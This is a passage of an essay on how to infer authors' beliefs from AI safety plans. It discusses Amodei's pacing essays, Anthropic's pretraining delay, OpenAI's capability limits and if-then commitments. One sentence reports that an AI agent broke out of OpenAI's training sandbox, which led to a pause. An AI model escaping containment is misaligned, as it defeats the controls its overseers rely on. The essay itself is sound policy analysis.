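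Speakers usually state their forecasts, but we can work back from a forecast to the missing values only if it is numerical, as we could if Ana published her estimate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fridman that superintelligence would emerge gradually. This forecast is explicit, but we can't put it into the rule because it doesn't include a number.

### Disputes about risk and disputes about plans

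Koçak and colleagues also used the models to find where people disagree. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 82% of these pairs. For each inconsistent pair, the researchers looked for premises that contradicted each other, then identified the *root* disagreements, which would remain if the two people settled their other differences.

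Both LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models identified seven disagreements between the two men, three of which were roots. These were whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could stop bad ones before the damage was irreversible, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when there may be no second chance.

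The table, which leaves out definitions, compares the types of premise in the paired arguments about existential risk with the types of root disagreement. If people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, the two columns would match.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
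| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict about 74% of the time, and they agreed on exactly which premises it involved about 60% of the time. But the differences in the table are large, and they remained when the researchers accounted for the same conclusions appearing in many pairs. So podcast guests who disagree about existential risk probably disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause.

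People who disagree about *plans* may not do so for the same reasons. This comparison mainly covers conclusions about how great the danger is and whether people can control it. A person can reach those conclusions without deciding how bad a disaster would be compared with delay. Ana and Mia both put the chance of disaster at 10%. If they discussed only the size of the risk on the podcast, the models would detect no disagreement between them, even though one wants to pause AI and the other wants to proceed.

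Values played a larger part in one example that involved a recommendation. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but Altman isn't worried about the transition, while Dalio wants governments to treat it as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements are about causes. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without help. The other two are about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action. The example illustrates how values can start to matter when the question changes from what will happen to what to do, but it is only one pair, and disagreements about values made up only 6.7% of the root disagreements about jobs overall.

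Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method misses conflicts over values because speakers leave values unstated. They reply that the models add the missing evaluations, which can then count as disagreements. The method found that values played a larger part in arguments about whether AI could replace human relationships, although there were too few of these arguments to be sure. But the accuracy of an added evaluation depends on how well the model infers what the speaker meant. If the models add only that both sides think extinction is bad, the method will show agreement about values even if the speakers would accept different risks.

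### Filling gaps charitably

Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. Readers normally complete one by assuming that the author is reasoning sensibly and adding whatever premise would make the argument work. Sometimes only one premise is plausible. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the models added the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary.

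The missing premise in Yampolskiy's argument is harder to supply. He compares guaranteeing AI safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely, but past failures don't prove his conclusion that a guarantee is impossible. A more charitable reader might add instead that nobody ever *could* keep such software free of bugs. Better methods of checking software would be a good reply to the first premise but not to the second, because if the second is true, no method could ever be good enough.

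Charitable reading becomes more misleading when the missing premise is about how much risk to accept. Suppose an author writes only that AI might cause a disaster, so governments should pause it. Under the toy rule, this conclusion follows only if the chance of disaster is above a threshold set by the stakes. A reader who shares Ben's view of the stakes will think the author must put the chance above a third, while a reader who shares Ana's view will think it need only be above about 5%. Each reader has worked out what they would have to believe themselves to agree with the author. If the author is Ana, who puts the chance at 10%, the first reader is wrong about her because they tried to make her argument sound reasonable.

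An uncharitable reader would do no better, since they would add premises they found foolish. It is safer to complete the argument in several ways and keep only what all the versions have in common. In this example, that leaves only what we could infer from the recommendation alone.

Using two language models doesn't solve this problem, because DeepSeek and Claude learned from large amounts of similar text and may fill a gap with the same assumption. A human reviewer who shares that assumption would also find the result convincing. Like the head of planning whom Dewar's team surprised, the author may never have considered the missing premise, or might reject it on hearing it.

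### Reasons chosen for an audience

Authors may leave a value unstated because everyone shares it or because their readers would dislike it. For example, someone who would accept a small risk of war to enforce a pause has good reason not to say so in a plan meant for Congress. A reader who assumed that every unstated value was too obvious to mention would think this author's values were more conventional than they are.

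Authors also choose which reasons to include. Suppose Ben wants stronger security for model weights because he fears that an AI will escape. He writes to a senator who finds that fear absurd but worries about China, so he argues only that China might steal the weights. He may sincerely believe this. Even a perfect method for extracting arguments from his letter would find only the one about China, and refuting it wouldn't change his recommendation.

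Koçak and colleagues analyze the reasoning that people express, and they acknowledge that it may differ from the reasoning that led people to their opinions. They assume that speakers are trying to be coherent, but not that they are honest. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The researchers suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to argue their case more fully, so the difference may partly reflect how much resistance speakers expected.

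The AI Now Institute and its partners accuse AI industry leaders of publicly warning of human extinction and calling for regulation while privately lobbying against rules that would hold them accountable. In their view, talk of distant threats and new agencies helps companies delay the enforcement of existing laws. If they are right, a reader who took the companies' public reasons at face value would be badly misled about what the companies want.

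The three groups were campaigning against these companies, so their account also needs some caution. Lobbying against a particular law doesn't prove a company is insincere about regulation, just as Dean Ball's opposition to SB 1047 didn't mean he opposed every law on AI safety. But the accusation is plausible enough to make a company's published reasons weak evidence of its motives when it would benefit from people believing those reasons.

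Their own proposal also shows how authors can use a reason without clearly endorsing it. The groups report the industry's warnings of extinction, then argue that with such high stakes nobody should simply trust the companies. This argument can persuade both readers who fear extinction and readers who think the companies are exaggerating. The groups briefly mention existential risk again when comparing AI with new drugs, in a sentence that relies partly on what AI developers say about their own products. Most of their recommendations concern privacy, discrimination and competition, and someone who thought the chance of extinction was zero could support nearly all of them.

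## What in a plan narrows down the beliefs behind it

An author can pick reasons to please an audience, but some parts of a plan are hard to explain unless the author holds particular beliefs. A reader can judge how much a part reveals by asking how likely people with different beliefs would have been to write it.

Suppose A and B are two belief profiles that an author might have, and R is something the author recommends. The reader starts with some odds between A and B, perhaps from knowing how common each profile is among people who publish plans. After reading the recommendation, the odds should be

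P(A | R) / P(B | R) = P(A) / P(B) × P(R | A) / P(R | B).

P(R | A) is the chance that someone with profile A would recommend R. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the only part that depends on the recommendation. If people with either profile are equally likely to recommend R, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Ana and Ben would accept or reject the same partial pauses, so the ratio is 1 for all of them.

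### Three kinds of author

Imagine that everyone who writes about AI and China is one of three kinds of person:

- **Hawks** think China is the main danger and would cheat on any agreement.
- **Doves** think AI itself is the main danger, and that China would agree to slow down if the US stopped restricting its chips.
- **Bargainers** also think AI itself is the main danger, but believe China will agree only if the restrictions hurt.

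The first number in each cell of the table is an invented chance that a person with that profile would recommend the measure. The second is how likely the reader should think that profile is after seeing the recommendation, having started with a third for each profile. The second numbers in each row add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Recommendation | Hawk | Dove | Bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|
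| Technical staff for the government | 90% → 33% | 90% → 33% | 90% → 33% |
| Export controls on chips | 80% → 53% | 10% → 7% | 60% → 40% |
| A slowdown agreed with China | 10% → 7% | 80% → 53% | 60% → 40% |

Nearly everyone wants technical staff, so that recommendation tells the reader almost nothing about the author's beliefs. Export controls are contested, so when a plan recommends them, the chance that its author is a dove falls from 33% to 7%.

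Some real plans consist largely of measures like the one in the top row. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy that would have the US keep its options open because much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. The strategy includes regulatory expertise, emergency plans and tools for verifying possible agreements, all of which hawks, doves and bargainers could want. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories, likewise asks only for help in developing the tools to slow AI down. One signatory's comment stresses cyberattacks by AI agents, and another warns that a badly implemented system could make things worse.

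### Packages and double counting

Suppose a plan recommends both export controls and an agreed slowdown. Judging by either measure alone, a bargainer would be only the second most likely author, but few hawks or doves would recommend both. If 5% of hawks, 5% of doves and 50% of bargainers would recommend both, the chance that the author is a bargainer is 50/60, or about 83%.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes this combination of coordinating with China on safety and keeping export controls. The Internet Governance Project considered such a combination incoherent, but a bargainer would recommend it. So would someone who doubts that talks will work and wants the controls as insurance. The table leaves out this fourth kind of person, and inferring beliefs from a plan can go wrong when the list of profiles is incomplete.

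How much a plan reveals about the beliefs behind it also depends on how common each profile is. If hawks were ten times as common as doves and ten times as common as bargainers, a plan with both measures would be equally likely to come from a hawk or a bargainer, at about 48% each.

Adding recommendations doesn't always add much evidence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei is asking for three chip bills: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. In the table, export controls are eight times as likely to come from a hawk as from a dove, so the first bill shifts the odds towards the hawk by a factor of 8. The other bills add much less, because people who support one of them will usually support the others. If 95% of the hawks who back one bill also back the next, and so do 90% of the doves, the next bill shifts the odds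 by a factor of only about 1.06. A reader who treated the three bills as independent would count the factor of 8 three times and conclude that the odds had shifted by a factor of 512.

The same caution applies to endorsements. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly co-signed Amodei's September call. Each had an obvious reason to respond once the other had, so their two signatures provide less than twice as much evidence about beliefs as one would.

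### Details worth looking for

An option that an author explicitly rejects reveals more about their beliefs than one they leave out, because we at least know that they considered it. Many proposals for a federal AI law include *preemption*, which would stop states from passing their own. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposes broad preemption and says that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect companies from liability for the harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted a mild federal law to replace stricter state ones would be unlikely to say this. It's still possible, because Amodei wants states to be free to go further in "most areas", and the exceptions could matter.

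A sacrifice is informative when people with one profile would accept it much more readily than people with another. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Someone who only claimed to want shared measures would probably have kept the scores secret. Anthropic published its own figures on December 4, but this is weaker evidence of the same priorities, because by then keeping them secret would have looked bad.

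A sacrifice that someone doesn't make can also raise doubts about their stated beliefs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* covers whether Anthropic was buying too little compute, given that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. If Amodei privately expected slower progress, that would explain buying less. But a company that believed the forecast could also buy less, because buying for a boom that arrives a year late might ruin it. To know which explanation is more likely, we would need to know how much money Anthropic could afford to lose.

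When a plan gives numbers, readers can check what a measure would achieve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period before a company can use a significantly better model to improve its successors. The suggested period is 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. The AI Futures Project's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Someone who thought alignment needed another ten years might support the rule as a start but couldn't think it was enough.

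Anthropic itself will try a waiting period of only 14 days. The gap between 14 and 60 days suggests that Amodei thinks waiting is a bigger disadvantage when competitors don't have to. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him explaining that even 14 days prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one.

Authors may also say in a plan when they would do something else. Lifland and colleagues want the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If, and only if, that fails and China seems determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Their beliefs about China therefore affect what they would do after the pause, but apparently not the pause itself. A hawk who expected China to cheat would be unlikely to start with a pause.

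Finally, authors sometimes change their minds and say why. Early in 2026 Amodei was arguing for pressing ahead, but in September he wrote that AI companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. If that was the real reason, the speed of progress was a crux for him. But other events, including the July letter from AI companies' employees, could also have changed his mind. Dean Ball's change of position after OpenAI released o1 is better evidence of a crux, because he had said in advance what would change his mind.

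### If-then commitments

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called promises of this kind *if-then commitments*. A developer promises to have specified protections in place if a model reaches some dangerous ability, and to delay releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get it to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published similar policies.

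The toy rule for pausing shows why a trigger reveals more about an author's beliefs than an unconditional demand does. Let r = (p × L) / ((1 − p) × C), so that an author wants a pause when r is above 1. Ana's and Ben's ratios are both 2, and Tom's is 18. If a reader knows only that someone wants a pause, r could be anything above 1.

Suppose instead that the author wants a pause *until* models pass a certain test, and everyone agrees that a pass is three times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. A pass would divide r by 3. Since the author would then proceed, r must now be below 3. That fits Ana and Ben but rules out Tom, who would still want a pause after the test. Similarly, if Mia said that she would proceed *unless* models failed a test, and a fail would triple r, we would know that her r was between a third and 1. (It is about 0.56.)

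This shows how close Ana and Ben each are to changing course and what sort of evidence would persuade them to, which is most of what a critic looking for a crux needs to know. It doesn't let the critic tell their forecasts apart.

The triggers have had mixed results. One worked as intended in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help to people making biological or chemical weapons. But in April 2025 OpenAI had revised its policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back on its own whenever its protections fell short, and made a delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors.

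These revisions indicate that competitors' actions had been a crux for both companies, or had become one. The original promises concerned only what the models could do, so someone reading them would have thought that the companies would stop if a model was dangerous enough, whatever their competitors did.

Triggers can also be too vague to reveal much. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers until they have "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems". A very cautious person and a fairly relaxed one could both accept this, because they would interpret "sufficiently" and "serious" differently.

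### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In the same essay, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

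Several kinds of people could have made this announcement:

- Someone who thinks that AI could cause a disaster, but that careful developers can make the risk very small. This is how Amodei describes his own view.
- Someone who thinks the risk will stay high whatever Anthropic does, but would be higher still if Anthropic dropped out.
- Someone who mostly fears theft and wants better locks before training a model that is more worth stealing.
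- Someone who wants Anthropic to look responsible without giving up much.

The announcement is hard to reconcile with the belief that misaligned AI is a fantasy, or that losing even a few weeks to China would be intolerable. Unless Amodei is insincere, it also rules out the view that everyone should stop now.

The more Anthropic stands to lose from the delay, the stronger the evidence that it isn't mere publicity. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research at Anthropic continues, though they think their model slightly underestimates the postponement. Both could be right, since a product that comes out six weeks late may lose a lot of sales even if research is hardly any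 slower. Anthropic's loss matters more than the two or three days for judging Amodei's sincerity, though the days matter more for judging how much safer the delay makes anyone.

Anthropic is also giving up more than pretraining time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

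Suppose a sincerely worried company would have a 40% chance of taking such steps, and one that only wanted good publicity would have a 20% chance. A reader who began with even odds should then think sincerity twice as likely as publicity. A year's delay would be rarer but might be much stronger evidence. If the chances were 5% and 0.5%, the same reader should think sincerity ten times as likely. Goertzel argued that Amodei's September call for a joint slowdown was designed to fail. The November delay is some evidence against that, because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else to agree, but it is far from conclusive at these odds.

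A plan also reveals more when no incident prompted it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in September an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's training sandbox, a closed-off environment, and the company stopped training or testing its strongest models for a time. Nearly any company might stop after that, if only to find out what had happened, so OpenAI's pause reveals less about its general view of the danger.

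### What critics inferred from Amodei's essay

Anthropic's strategy is to build leading models while setting an example that other companies copy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz, one of Amodei's critics, uses this strategy to infer a belief that Amodei's essay leaves partly unstated. He writes that Amodei *has* to think good management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify the strategy.

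This seems too strong. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25% without Anthropic and 20% with it. Anthropic would then reduce the risk by building AI, even though 20% is hardly acceptable. Amodei explains the founding of the company partly as a way to reduce the overall risk compared with a world without it. The strategy does require the belief that Anthropic's good example outweighs the extra speed it adds to the race, and Mowshowitz doubts that too.

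Amodei nevertheless makes the stronger claim, writing that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". So Mowshowitz is right about what Amodei says he believes, but we know this from Amodei's words, not his strategy.

Lifland and colleagues infer from how sparingly Amodei mentions international coordination that he thinks the risk can become very small without it. They acknowledge that he doesn't say so. I would give this evidence less weight than they do, because most of his essay is about what a US law should contain, and it restates his September proposal to seek coordination with China. Someone who thought a treaty was essential could have written the essay as a companion to that proposal. But such a person would also have had good reason to say that the law couldn't work alone, so his not saying so is still slight evidence that Lifland and colleagues are right.

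Amodei's stated reasons add most to what his plan reveals when he explains why he rejects pausing. He gives three: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. On safety he adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This comes close to naming a crux, because he identifies the belief and says what he would do if he lost it. But he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind or how small a chance of disaster counts as safe, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the condition had been met.

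### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal on the same day. They propose evolving limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest perplexity as a shared measure. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes Pachocki's version as a series of commitments not to cross each limit until developers can understand and monitor AI well enough. These are if-then commitments that do not yet include numbers.

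The proposal could come from someone who doubts that alignment will work and wants monitoring to keep up, someone who trusts alignment but fears that people will become powerless anyway, or someone who would happily slow down if rivals did the same. It could also come from someone who expects the limits never to constrain OpenAI. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads it more or less like this, as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

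Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, it is about as likely to come from someone who wants strict limits as from someone who wants lax ones, so readers can learn little from it about its author's beliefs. Downes instead concludes that the limits are empty.

One of the stated reasons narrows down the beliefs behind the plan. Reece quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Someone who would remove every limit once alignment was solved would be unlikely to write that. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, which makes it unlikely that either man wants a halt now.

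Altman and Brockman's most quotable statement, that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, reveals less about their beliefs. It ranks two outcomes but contains no forecast. Someone could say it whether they put the chance of losing control at 50% or at one in a million. It also requires no sacrifice until someone has to choose between the two outcomes.

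OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with Ilya Sutskever in 2023, raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how fast leading AI systems improved each year. The idea of a limit is therefore not new for Altman and Brockman, and we shouldn't assume that they only recently became worried.

Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, accepts the aim but objects to relying on perplexity. Perplexity depends only on pretraining, so it doesn't capture what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

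In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Someone who wanted AI to stop improving at some point would need other limits as well, and Pachocki does propose using other measurements.

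Despite his objections, Kaplan does not oppose limits. He writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and offers to work on shared measures. He and Pachocki disagree at least about what perplexity can do, but they may agree about the danger.

More broadly, Reece thinks Amodei is more concerned about how fast AI advances and OpenAI about how much smarter than people it gets. This reading has some merit, since a waiting period makes sense to someone who thinks researchers mainly need time, and a limit on ability makes sense to someone who thinks some systems would be too capable to control however long we prepared. But the documents are weaker evidence of different beliefs than this contrast suggests, because OpenAI's limits can loosen as safety methods improve and Amodei wants the government to be able to block models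 that present an unacceptable risk.

### Questions for the author

Some of what a reader wants to know isn't in either document, and only the authors can supply it. A reader can usefully ask them what they would recommend if one of their beliefs changed and the others stayed the same.

| For | Question | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | If China were certain to keep an agreement to pause, would you support one? | Whether rivals cooperate |
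| Amodei | If the US were five years ahead of China, how long would you delay training? | The size of the lead |
| Amodei | If the next model had a known 2% chance of causing human extinction, would you train it? What about 10%? | The danger |
| Altman and Brockman | If a model were certainly aligned, how far beyond human ability would you let it go? | Whether alignment works |
| Altman and Brockman | If one leading company refused to accept the limits, would you still keep to them? | Whether rivals cooperate |

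If Amodei answered yes to the first question, his objection to a pause would depend on China, and a critic could focus on whether an agreement was possible. If he answered no, the benefits of AI or his confidence in building it safely must be reason enough for him to object. Because the third question gives the odds, his answer would show roughly where his threshold is. The question specifies extinction because he might otherwise have a milder disaster in mind.

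Someone with more reasons than they need might keep their recommendation whichever single reason we asked them to set aside. Amodei has three reasons for rejecting a pause, and perhaps any one of them would be enough. We would then need to ask about removing each pair of reasons, which takes three more questions, and then about removing all three. This soon becomes impractical, since eight reasons would give 255 combinations to ask about.

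An author may also read more into a supposition than the questioner intends, as with Ida and the safety law. It helps to add that nothing else about the world is different, or to ask separately how the author would react to learning that the supposition is true.

The answers deserve limited trust. In experiments, people tend to name larger sums when they don't have to pay them. A 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues found that the median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one. People also misjudge their own reactions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's worried participants did. And some answers are hard for a chief executive to give in public. Altman could hardly announce that OpenAI would break the limits as soon as a rival did, even if he expected it to.

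In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling as needed, but can't solve the problem alone. It would be worth asking Pachocki what "as needed" means before OpenAI has to make that decision. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, so if it later departs from his answer, it should at least explain why.

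Answers about upcoming decisions are easier to check. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January 2027, after a delay of "at least" six weeks. Someone could ask Amodei in December which test results or security problems would make him wait longer, and compare his answer with what Anthropic does when the results come in.
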